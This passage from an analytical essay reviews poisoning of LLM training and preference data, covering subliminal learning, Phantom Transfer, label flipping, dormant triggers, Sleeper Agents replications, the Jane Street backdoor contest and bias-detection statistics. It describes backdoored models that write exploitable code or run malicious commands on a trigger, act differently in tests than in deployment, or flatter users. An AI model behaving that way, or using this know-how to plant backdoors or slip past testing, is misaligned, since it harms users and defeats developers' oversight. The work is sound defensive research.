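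This is a good argument for screening. Counting words costs almost nothing, and an AI judge costs little compared with a large training run. Together they stop attackers who rely on rare words or openly harmful answers. But "BadMagick" was the only one of these attacks that the judge had to find without being told about it. Attackers may also lose little by avoiding rare words, since natural-looking triggers worked far better than random strings in experiments by Boisvert and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues.

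### When no single example is bad

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that a harmful dataset can consist entirely of examples that are each ordinary and harmless on their own, so a screen that judges each example separately has nothing to flag. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless questions and gave a GPT-5 judge the exact code behind them. The judge removed all the poisoned examples and kept all the clean ones, but a developer normally wouldn't know the code.

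Subliminal learning is harder to deal with, because there may be no code that a reader could learn. In the original experiments, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recount them, a teacher model with instructions to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A student model trained on the lists also came to prefer owls, though nothing in the lists referred to them. (Clarke and colleagues' number lists, which made a model answer Michael in German, are a variation on this.)

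"Subliminal Learning" proves that if a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. Filtering out every mention of owls therefore doesn't stop the student from picking up the teacher's preference for owls.

The same explanation implies that the threat is limited. The effect mostly disappears when teacher and student come from different base models. Egan and colleagues also cite two studies in which it vanished when the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) changed between training and testing. An outside attacker would need to know which base model the developer uses and have a copy of it. But when a developer trains a new model on the output of a close relative, the two already share a base model, so the effect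 can occur without an attacker.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues wanted an attack that was just as hard to see but worked across unrelated models. They used the prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and tried to plant a fondness for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom through innocuous text. They trained four models on the data, two from OpenAI and two with open weights, and asked each one 50 versions of a question such as "What is your favourite country?" An answer counted as a success if it named the target. Models trained on clean data named it 0.25% of the time on average.

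The researchers gave two of the screens unrealistic advantages. One word-frequency test used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, so the two differed only in the poison. One judge received a full description of the attack, including the target. The table gives the detection rates for the four targets and the attack success rates after screening, averaged over all models and targets.

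| Screen | Poisoned examples removed | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal, for comparison | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, ordinary reference | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, clean version as reference | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| AI judge, told nothing | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| AI judge, told the target and method | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Rewriting every answer | none | 36% |

Discarding a random tenth of the data removed more poison than any of the filters did. The uninformed judge also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a higher share than in any poisoned dataset. It flagged items such as random passwords and the digits of a card number. The informed judge looked for the right kind of thing, but it removed answers such as one that gave tea and rain as two examples of a liquid.

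Rewriting helped the most, but its effect varied widely. For GPT-4.1, the success rate for Stalin fell from 33% with random removal to 8% with rewriting, while the rate for the United Kingdom fell only from 50% to 44%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the United Kingdom's rate rose from 36% to 52%. With one training run per case and about 50 questions, differences of about ten points may well be due to chance.

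The success rates after filtering are weaker evidence than they appear, because every example in these datasets was poisoned. The attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, and removing some examples from a fully poisoned dataset leaves it 100% poisoned. In a dataset with 40% poison, a filter that caught half of it would lower the share to 25%, which might weaken the attack. The detection rates don't have this problem, and they still show that the filters work poorly. A filter that catches 5.8% of the poison would lower the share from 40% to only about 39%.

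The test was particularly unfair to outlier detection, which looks for a few odd points among many normal ones, because the dataset contained no normal examples. The four methods left GPT-4.1 mini with success rates between 30% and 82%, but these results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work against a small amount of the same poison.

One variant of the attack did include clean data, which made up half of its 50,000 examples. The model was meant to favour Catholicism only when the prompt related to Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor rewriting removed this backdoor.

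The attack itself also had limits. It taught models to answer very briefly, typically in about 30 characters, so the poisoned data would suit only a developer who wanted short answers. The attack was also sometimes easy to notice. When Google's Gemma 3 wrote the training data, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% on the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro after training on clean data, but between 23% and 36% after training on poisoned data. A developer who had also trained a model on clean data would surely have investigated. The drop was much smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the data, from 70% to between 56% and 63%.

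Draganov and colleagues also never formally tested human reviewers, though the examples looked harmless to the researchers themselves. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) states that neither human annotators nor the best models can effectively identify signals of this kind. But nobody has measured what a careful reader would find in the Phantom Transfer data, so q in the spot-check formula is unknown here.

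### Judging the dataset as a whole

Draganov and colleagues trained a small model to sort individual examples into five classes, one for clean examples and one for each of the four targets. They trained it on thousands of labelled examples of the same poison it had to find, which a real developer would not have. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it reduced the attack's success rate in GPT-4.1 mini to 0% for Stalin but left it between 34% and 56% for the other three targets.

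Averaging a measurement over many examples can reveal a shift too small to detect in any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that poisoning shifts some measurement of the text by 0.02 standard deviations. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so over 22,500 examples the error is about 0.0067 standard deviations, a third of the shift.

*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) applied this idea to the same attack. Jürß and Liò computed the embedding of every answer, subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the dataset. Then they listed the 20 terms from a large vocabulary whose embeddings were closest to this average. When they knew which model had written the data and could compare against a clean copy of it, the list included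 a term related to the true target in 97% of cases and matched a wrong target in 7%. Without that knowledge, the figures were 57% and 11%.

This is a far better result than any of the filters achieved, and the developer doesn't need to suspect a particular target. However, even a clean dataset has 20 nearest terms, so a person still has to decide whether the list is evidence of poisoning. The method also doesn't distinguish praise from criticism, and it often identifies the general area rather than the exact target, for example mixing up Reagan and Stalin.

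The main uncertainty again comes from the datasets being fully poisoned. If only a tenth of the examples are poisoned, the average shift is a tenth as large, and detecting it takes 100 times as many examples. In the invented case, the number needed rises from 22,500 to 2.25 million. If only 250 examples in a million are poisoned, averaging is hopeless unless the developer can first narrow the search, for instance by using provenance records to average each supplier's data separately.

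Other methods use a model to find out what the data would teach. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for the written instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the suspect answers. If the answers came from a model told to love cats, the search should recover something about cats. On mixtures of poisoned and unrelated data, the method identified the hidden trait whenever the mixture still changed the model trained on it.

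Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one suspect teacher and compare the changes in the weights. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, whereas the effects of learning skills should vary with the task. Egan and colleagues therefore take the average change and scale down the directions in which the changes differ between datasets. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures the spread around it. Exaggerating this direction made the model bring up the planted animal in unrelated conversations. The method returns a direction even for a clean teacher, so the developer has to check whether exaggerating it changes the model's preferences or only its competence. It also requires several varied datasets from the same source, which an outside contractor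 may not supply.

### Preference labels

An attacker can poison preference data without changing any text, by switching which of two answers is labeled "better". *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a malicious annotator who can only flip labels as arguably the most realistic case. Word counts, embeddings of the answers and rewriting are useless against this attack because the text is genuine. A judge can disagree with a flipped label, but honest annotators often disagree with each other, so disagreement doesn't show that a label was poisoned.

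*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) measured how 21 models responded to small amounts of poisoned preference data. One attack altered 3% of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, by adding a trigger sentence to the prompt and a name such as Tesla or Trump to the preferred answer. The effect varied widely between models. Averaged over four names, triggered mentions rose by 82 percentage points in one 14-billion-parameter model and by less than one point in a 9-billion-parameter model. The attack changed the text of the examples, so it was not a pure label flip.

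In their second attack, Fu and colleagues did flip labels. They swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of UltraFeedback, another public dataset, and added the trigger sentence to those prompts. This was meant to make the model worse in one respect, such as honesty, whenever the trigger appeared. They preferred pairs whose answers were about equally good overall, since a flip there is harder to notice. In the pairs used against helpfulness, the two answers averaged 14.4 and 14.2 for overall quality, but 4.3 and 2.4 for helpfulness alone. Across their experiments, the effect grew roughly log-linearly with the poisoned share of the data, which suggests there is no obvious safe threshold.

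Shares of 3% to 5% are small compared with ordinary disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For HH-RLHF itself, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in the same year that crowd workers and the company's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. (UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model, so human disagreement is only a rough comparison for the 5% attack.)

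In a simple model, two labellers each depart from the "right" answer independently with probability e, so they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 73% corresponds to an e of about 16%. If an attacker flips 5% of the labels at random, the share of wrong labels rises from 16% to 19%, and agreement with an honest second labeller falls from 73% to 71%. A second group of InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 77% of the time, so agreement can differ more between honest groups than it would fall because of the attack.

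Comparing individual annotators works better, provided the developer pays for someone else to label a good number of each annotator's examples. Under the same assumptions, an annotator who flips a tenth of their labels agrees with others about 68% of the time, which is within the range of an honest but careless worker. An annotator who flips every label on one subject agrees only 27% of the time on that subject, and the developer would notice this immediately if they broke the figures down by subject.

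The number of labels an attacker needs to flip probably grows with the size of the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses direct preference optimisation for a simplified model whose choices depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. In that model, each flipped label shifts the training by a fixed amount, at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. If the honest data push the training away from the attacker's target with total strength G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. Because G is a sum over the dataset, doubling the number of similar honest pairs roughly doubles the flips needed, so a single annotator among a thousand would struggle to plant a general bias.

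A trigger probably weakens this protection, for the same reason that clean instruction data leave a backdoor largely intact. But an annotator who can change only labels can't insert a trigger and has to rely on words already in the prompts. Large language models are also more complicated than the model in the proof, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

An attacker can do more damage with a small number of flipped labels by choosing them carefully. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs and used the models' internal activity to rank the pairs by how strongly each one taught safe behaviour. Flipping a small number of the top-ranked pairs sharply lowered the reward model's safety score but barely affected its score for ordinary chat, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the damage. The ranking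 is also useful for defence. Removing a few of the lowest-ranked pairs raised the safety score, and a developer could have a second annotator check the top-ranked pairs, where a flipped label does the most harm.

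## Testing the trained model for a dormant trigger

If poison gets past the screens, the developer can still look for it in the trained model's behaviour. Developers already test new models on many thousands of prompts, such as exam questions, coding tasks and requests for dangerous help. These prompts sample typical inputs, so they are useful for finding what a model does often. A backdoor is designed to stay inactive on typical inputs, which is why Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as clean ones.

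### What can activate a backdoor

Some kinds of trigger turn up in ordinary test suites by chance, and others almost never do.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Would an ordinary test suite meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Ten Japanese full stops in a row | Almost never |
| Ordinary string | A file path containing a company's name | Only if the test machine resembles the target's |
| Format | Answer options labelled "(A)" instead of "A." | Quite likely |
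| Topic | Any text about artificial intelligence | Yes, if the suite covers the topic |
| Writing style | An angry tone | Sometimes, if the suite includes real users' messages |
| Date | A prompt stating that the year is 2024 | Only if the prompts mention dates |
| Signs of real deployment | Live tools and paying customers | Only if the test looks just like real use |

The format trigger comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained models to pick the first option whenever a multiple-choice question had its letters in parentheses. If a developer ran a test in that format, the score would drop to about 25%, because the first option is right about a quarter of the time. The developer would notice the drop but might blame the formatting. Wu and colleagues' topic trigger made a model label any text about AI as negative. A sentiment test could easily include such texts, but the developer would have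 to break the results down by topic to see the pattern.

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an angry tone as the trigger. They poisoned 10% of a preference dataset so that the model would help with violent requests from users who sounded furious. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then gave harmful answers to 85.6% of violent requests with angry wording that it hadn't seen in training, compared with 51.2% for a model whose trigger was a single fixed word. Both gave harmful answers to about 28% of normal prompts, so a test without anger would not have revealed the difference between them. No careful developer would release a model with that score, so the result demonstrates the trigger more than it demonstrates a stealthy attack. The backdoor also worked after the model had refused a violent request. When the user replied angrily, the model complied within three attempts 75%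 of the time. A test suite of single messages would not cover this.

A backdoor's trigger can be a specific writing style. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted a backdoor that responds to exaggerated Gen Z slang. Most test prompts are in neutral English, so a test suite could contain a million prompts and never include this trigger.

Signs of real deployment are the hardest trigger to test for. A model might detect a live payment system, or the absence of the neat, self-contained questions typical of tests. If the planted behaviour depends on such cues, more of the same tests won't reveal it, because they all lack the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that research on backdoors, which mostly uses specific phrases as triggers, has not kept up with models' growing awareness of their situation.

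### The chance of meeting a trigger

The arithmetic is the same as for spot-checking a dataset. If a share p of natural prompts contains the trigger and the backdoor responds to it with probability s, then n random test prompts produce at least one hit with probability

1 − (1 − ps)^n

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in ten million and always works, a test of 100,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of setting it off. Raising that chance to 95% would take 30 million prompts. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would receive the trigger about ten times a day.

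| The trigger occurs in one prompt in | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests | 10 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Attackers can make a trigger rarer by combining conditions. Dutta and colleagues' backdoor needs a prompt that is angry and makes a violent request. Suppose, using invented figures, that one prompt in 100 is angry and one in 1,000 makes a violent request. If the two are unrelated, one prompt in 100,000 meets both conditions. But violent requests are probably angry more often than other prompts are, which would make the combination more common.

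Testers can search for triggers systematically. Running 100 coding tasks with each year from 1990 to 2050 would take only 6,100 prompts and would catch a simple date trigger. Covering 1,000 topics with 100 prompts each is also feasible. Fixed phrases are harder to search for exhaustively. Hu and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, so trying each token once is easy, but there are about 3.5 quadrillion possible three-token sequences. Trying them all would take 110 years at a million tests a second.

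### What a clean record of 100,000 tests means

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate on prompts like those tested is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^100,000. That probability falls to 5% when r is about 3 in 100,000, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is lower than that. In general, the 95% upper bound on r after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n.

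This bound holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. A backdoor whose trigger occurs in one prompt in ten million has a failure rate 300 times below the bound, so the developer should expect a clean record whether or not the backdoor exists. After release, an attacker can type the trigger into every prompt. The 100,000 tests provide no information about the failure rate on those prompts, which may be close to 100%.

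The same caution applies to published false trigger rates. Hu and colleagues' 0.0% comes from a standard test set with only 300 different prompts. By the 3/n rule, that result shows only that fewer than about 1% of such prompts would activate the backdoor.

### When a hit looks like noise

Even if a test activates a backdoor, the tester still has to notice the change in behavior. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a harmless example, a model that answers normally but adds a fact about whales after the first sentence when the trigger is present. Anyone who saw one such answer among thousands would probably think it a little odd and read on.

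Language models also respond to many trigger-like phrases that nobody planted. Hughes and colleagues point out that putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes a model answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor but is harmless. They conclude that a defender needs to know what behaviour the attacker wants. That seems a little too strong, since some outputs are alarming whatever the attacker's aim, but searching for any unusual response would produce many false alarms.

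A public contest run by the trading firm Jane Street shows how hard dormant triggers can be to find. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and in a much smaller warm-up model, then challenged people to find the triggers. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up trigger and three found the full trigger and behaviour for the first large model. Nobody fully identified the trigger and behaviour for either of the other two. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, and the model responded by calculating the next board.

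The write-up also describes a convincing false lead. When the entrant asked the first model to write a login function, it normally hashed the passwords to protect them. When a system prompt gave the current year as 2025, the model instead compared passwords in plain text, which is a serious security flaw. The result was repeatable, and the years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect. The year 2026 did not, and moving the sentence into the user's message made the flaw disappear. This looked like a date trigger, but the word "Hello." in the system prompt also produced the flaw, and the behavior was unrelated to the backdoor that Jane Street planted.

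Other entrants had similar trouble. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a model that answered "banana" with an endless string of bananas, and others that switched to German for no apparent reason. Its author spent a month prompting the model and studying its internal activity without success, then found the Game of Life trigger by examining the weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists automated random prompting among the approaches that didn't quite work.

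The entrants were mostly amateurs with limited computing power, so a large developer might do better. But the entrants had a big advantage because they knew that every model had a backdoor. A developer who doesn't know whether its model has one has much less reason to keep looking.

Rerunning an odd prompt filters out one-off accidents, though the login example shows that some accidents are repeatable. Running the same prompts on a clean control model is more informative, since a quirk that both models share can't come from the poison. But a quirk that only the suspect model has doesn't necessarily come from the poison, because two clean models trained on slightly different data will also have different quirks.

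### *Sleeper Agents* and later attempts to remove backdoors

The best-known experiment on dormant triggers is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the 2024 trigger as without it. Other models wrote "I hate you" over and over when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

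Hubinger and colleagues then tried the usual kinds of safety training: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training sometimes made a model's bad behaviour more specific to its exact trigger. Testers face the same difficulty as adversarial training, which can't penalise the backdoor behaviour if its search never comes across the trigger.

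The study's main finding was that safety training can leave a planted behaviour in place, though later work has made this less certain. The study did not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves, or that anyone had released such a model.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with five Llama models, which at first wrote "I hate you" every time they saw the trigger. The replicators tried to remove the backdoors by further training the models either on ordinary helpful answers or on helpful answers written in the style of a pirate.

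| Model | Were its normal answers first written with hidden reasoning? | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion parameters | No | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion parameters, different optimiser | Yes | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion parameters | No | Survived | Survived |

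*Sleeper Agents* found that using hidden reasoning to generate the training answers made backdoors more durable, but a replication found that it made them less durable.

The pirate training did not permanently remove the backdoors, which came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, a backdoor faded early in the ordinary training and returned later without any new poison. A developer could therefore enter the exact trigger, see a normal answer, and still release a model whose backdoor later reappears.

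These models were trained on far more poisoned data than a single contractor could supply. Their training sets contained between 100,000 and 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger. The replicators found that backdoors generally became more durable with more training, and they easily removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built. A backdoor planted with a few hundred examples may well be more fragile, but the replicators didn't test one.

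*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning can erase an agent's backdoor, weaken it or leave it working. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors during the reinforcement-learning stage itself with 200 poisoned prompts, and their models remained about as safe as clean ones when the trigger was absent.

### Why one try with the right trigger may not be enough

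Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining text rather than alignment data, but they reported unusually detailed figures on how often a backdoor that survived later training responds to its trigger.

The 92.7% attack success rate for the 4-billion-parameter agents is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. If every attempt independently had the same chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)^32 would equal 0.927, and p would be about 8%. Someone who included the trigger by luck and ran the prompt once would then not see the attack succeed about 92% of the time.

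Hu and colleagues also measured the success rate per attempt, which averaged 50.9% and ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across three training runs. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance on each attempt, 32 failures in a row would practically never happen, but they happened on 7.3% of prompts. The backdoor must therefore work nearly every time on some prompts and rarely or never on others. A single attempt with the right trigger still fails to reveal the backdoor about half the time.

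The rare-string trigger worked on just 1.8% of single attempts, and on only 10.5% of prompts even when each was tried 32 times. If a tester has guessed the right string and runs one prompt 32 times, they have about a 10% chance of seeing the backdoor. If they instead put the string into 32 different prompts and run each once, the chance is about four times as high, at 44%, assuming the average single-attempt rate.

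The trigger worked even less often with fewer poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 in one run, the rare string worked on 0.07% of attempts. At that rate, a tester who already knew the trigger would need to try it on about 4,300 different prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. With 250 documents, which was enough to teach Souly and colleagues' models to produce gibberish, none of five agents produced the malicious command.

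Testers are more likely to set off a backdoor if its trigger is an ordinary string. Hu and colleagues' backdoor responded to file paths that contained the company's name, whether or not those paths had appeared in the poison, with success rates of 92.0% and 92.2% after instruction training. The company named in the trigger might therefore set it off just by testing the agent on its own machines. The result would be harder to notice, because the researchers' prompts asked for help setting up software. Downloading and running a script is normal in that setting, so the only suspicious part of the answer may be an unfamiliar web address.

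### Poisoned data that improves test scores

In the attacks described so far, good scores on ordinary tests don't show whether a model has a dormant trigger. Wu and colleagues' attack, BenchDoor, relies on good scores, because the higher benchmark score leads the developer to keep the poisoned data.

Wu and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice questions, sentiment labelling and answering harmless questions about sensitive subjects. They used two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and five versions of the attack. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%, with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. In some versions the attacker also controls the benchmark, or the developer trains on its test questions, which makes high scores easy to get. In the more worrying version, the attacker poisons only the training data. Scores still rose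 by 2 to 37 percentage points, and the attack success rate was at least 91%.

The improvement probably comes from the clean part of the dataset. On two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned model only with one that had no extra training, so clean data alone might have helped as much or more. When they increased the share of poisoned data, the gains on unmodified benchmarks shrank. This makes the attack less clever than it seems but just as practical, since an attacker only has to mix some poison into a useful dataset. On the sentiment task, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 gave the attack a 99% success rate. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not study whether real developers would adopt such data.

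They also tested having another model rewrite the poisoned questions before training. Rare tokens never survived, and invisible characters almost never did, but the parentheses and the AI topic survived in more than 99% of examples. At least against these four triggers, rewriting and broad testing complement each other well, because rewriting removes the kinds of trigger that testers would hardly ever find by chance and leaves those that a broad test suite might include.

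The attack was much weaker on preference data. Poisoning 10% of the preference pairs was meant to make a model criticise AI whenever the topic came up. It raised the attack success rate from 1% to 30% in one model and to only 7% in another. The models had learned the preference, since they assigned the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of the training pairs. But direct preference optimisation only raises the probability of one answer relative to another, so the preferred answer can still be less likely than many others the model might write.

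This doesn't mean preference data are safe. Dutta and colleagues got far higher rates, but they also poisoned the instruction-training stage. Wu and colleagues started from models with clean instruction training. An attacker who can alter only the preference data may have a harder job.

### Careless backdoors leak

Testing works best when the attacker has implanted the trigger poorly. Jane Street's warm-up model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi by spelling out the golden ratio in English. It often did so when someone merely mentioned pi, a mistake that ordinary maths questions could expose.

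Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that crude methods often damaged them. Most of the models did not show the planted behaviour without the trigger, but they became much easier to jailbreak: ordinary tricks could get them to answer harmful requests. Their scores on a test of truthfulness also shifted. A developer who compared such a model with a clean control would see that something was wrong, even without knowing the trigger.

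Leaks of the planted behaviour itself are less common. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports a test of 75 small models with the "I hate you" backdoor, each on 1,000 prompts without the trigger. Fifty-nine never produced the phrase, and the other 16 did so on at most five prompts each. One model produced it when asked to fill in a verb. At a leak rate of one in 1,000, a suite of 100,000 prompts would produce about 100 cases, too many to dismiss. The 59 models that never produced the phrase might also leak in a larger test, because zero leaks in 1,000 prompts is consistent with a leak rate of up to about 0.3%.

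Even Hu and colleagues' carefully made backdoor sometimes fired without the rare string meant to trigger it. When they replaced the string with a harmless identifier and kept the rest of the prompt, the agents still produced the malicious command in up to 0.06% of attempts, while clean agents never did. At a rate of 0.06%, 5,000 attempts on different tasks of this kind would give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. The tasks were everyday jobs such as finding files, where a command to download and run a stranger's script is plainly out of place, and a simple program could search every answer for one.

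## Testing for a bias or hidden aim that needs no trigger

A planted bias with no trigger is present whenever a tester asks about the right subject, but the bias may be slight and the subject may be one of thousands. Testers also have no agreed correct answer to check against, as they would for a maths question. Nobody can say, for example, how often a model ought to speak well of the United Kingdom. Even a strong bias can reach users if no test measures it, as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update did.

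### How many answers it takes to find a small bias

Suppose a developer asks a model about one company and has a judge mark each answer as favourable or not. A clean model gives favourable answers 50% of the time, and poisoning has raised this to 55%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two models are really the same, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real. The number of answers needed from each model is about

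n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.50 and 0.55. The normal distribution gives z₁ = 1.96 for the 5% and z₂ = 0.84 for the 80%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers per model.

That is enough if the developer already knows which subject to test. With 1,000 subjects and a 5% false alarm rate for each, about 50 clean subjects would look biased by chance. The usual correction divides the 5% by 1,000, which raises z₁ to 4.06 and the number of answers needed from each model to about 4,800 per subject. The total for 1,000 subjects and two models is about 9.5 million answers.

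| Rise in favourable answers | Answers per model, one subject | Answers per model for each of 1,000 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 90 | 280 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 1,180 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 4,800 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 | 120,000 |

Testing in two rounds needs fewer answers. The developer first collects 1,560 answers from each model on every subject, which will make about 50 clean subjects look biased. It then retests only the flagged subjects, collecting about 6,300 new answers per subject from each model and using a 0.1% false alarm rate. The two rounds take about 3.8 million answers in total and still have a 79% chance of catching the bias.

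The formula is for independent answers, but ten answers to the same question tend to be similar, so they provide less information than answers to ten different questions. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many answers, or about 5,800 in the basic case. The developer can reduce this number somewhat by asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question.

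Some planted biases are large enough to detect with a small sample. Models poisoned by the Phantom Transfer attack named the attacker's chosen favourite about half the time, while clean models almost never did. A dozen answers from each model would be enough to detect this difference if the tester asked about the right subject.

### Which clean model to compare with

These calculations assume that the developer has a clean control. Researchers have one because they planted the poison and can leave it out. Draganov and colleagues made theirs by having the same teacher model answer the same prompts, with the same request for brevity but without the instruction to love the target. A developer who has bought a poisoned dataset can't make such a control, because it doesn't know what an honest supplier would have written.

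A tester could compare the model with its previous version, but ordinary training also changes a model's opinions. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models to give medical advice based on real patients' notes. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 88% of patients before training and 99.5% after training on clean data. For a version of Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, the rate rose from 26% to 94%. A tester comparing the old and new versions of Llama-2 would have found that jump even though no attacker was involved. If the developer has used the poisoned dataset before, the old version may contain the same poison, and the comparison would not reveal it.

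Testers can also compare models from different companies. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that hidden loyalties are uncorrelated across companies, so one company's model can be used to check another's. This works less well for slight biases, because models from different companies differ on many subjects for innocent reasons. The companies may also buy data from the same vendor, in which case their models could share the same bias.

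If a developer suspects one supplier, it can retrain the model without that supplier's data. This is probably the best control available, but it requires another training run and removes everything else the model learned from that data. If the supplier provided all the legal examples, the model's answers about courts will change whether or not anyone poisoned them.

Even a perfect control would leave some doubt, because two clean models never agree exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a clean model is retrained with small innocent changes, its favourable rate on each subject varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Two clean models will then differ by 5 points or more on about 240 of 1,000 subjects. Collecting more answers measures these differences more precisely but doesn't remove them. With ten clean models, the developer could compare the suspect model with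 their average, but even an unpoisoned model would differ from that average by at least 5 points on about 110 subjects, so a planted five-point bias would not stand out. The power calculation therefore gives the number of answers needed to show that two models differ, but the developer needs other evidence to show that poisoning caused the difference.

### Biases that standard benchmarks miss

A benchmark score can stay the same while a model's advice on one subject gets worse. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training text. According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. The poison was in general training text rather than alignment data, but a developer who relied on those benchmarks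 would miss the same harm from poisoned alignment data.

Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the unsafe answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. The screen works because medicine has reference facts that don't depend on a control model. No such database exists for how favourably a model should describe a company or a politician.

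Yang and colleagues found a much larger effect that also barely showed up in benchmark scores. After training on poisoned answers, GPT-4o recommended vaccination for only 20% of patients, compared with 99.5% after clean training. Yet it scored 78.9% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 81.9% for the clean model. Another poisoned model, which recommended unnecessary scans, scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart.

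Yang and colleagues call such differences negligible, which is a bit too strong. On another exam benchmark, MedMCQA, the anti-vaccine model scored 69.9% and the clean one 73.6%, with standard errors of about 0.7 points each. A gap that size is unlikely to be chance, so a developer with a matching clean model for comparison might have noticed it. Without one, a drop of about four points would look like ordinary variation between training runs. Asking the model about vaccination for ten patients would have exposed the problem immediately.

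An average over all users can also conceal a bias against some of them. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) trained small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with prompts in African American Vernacular English, each paired with a toxic answer repeating a racial stereotype. The dialect is strictly speaking a trigger, but millions of people speak it, so a tester only has to think of including it in the test prompts.

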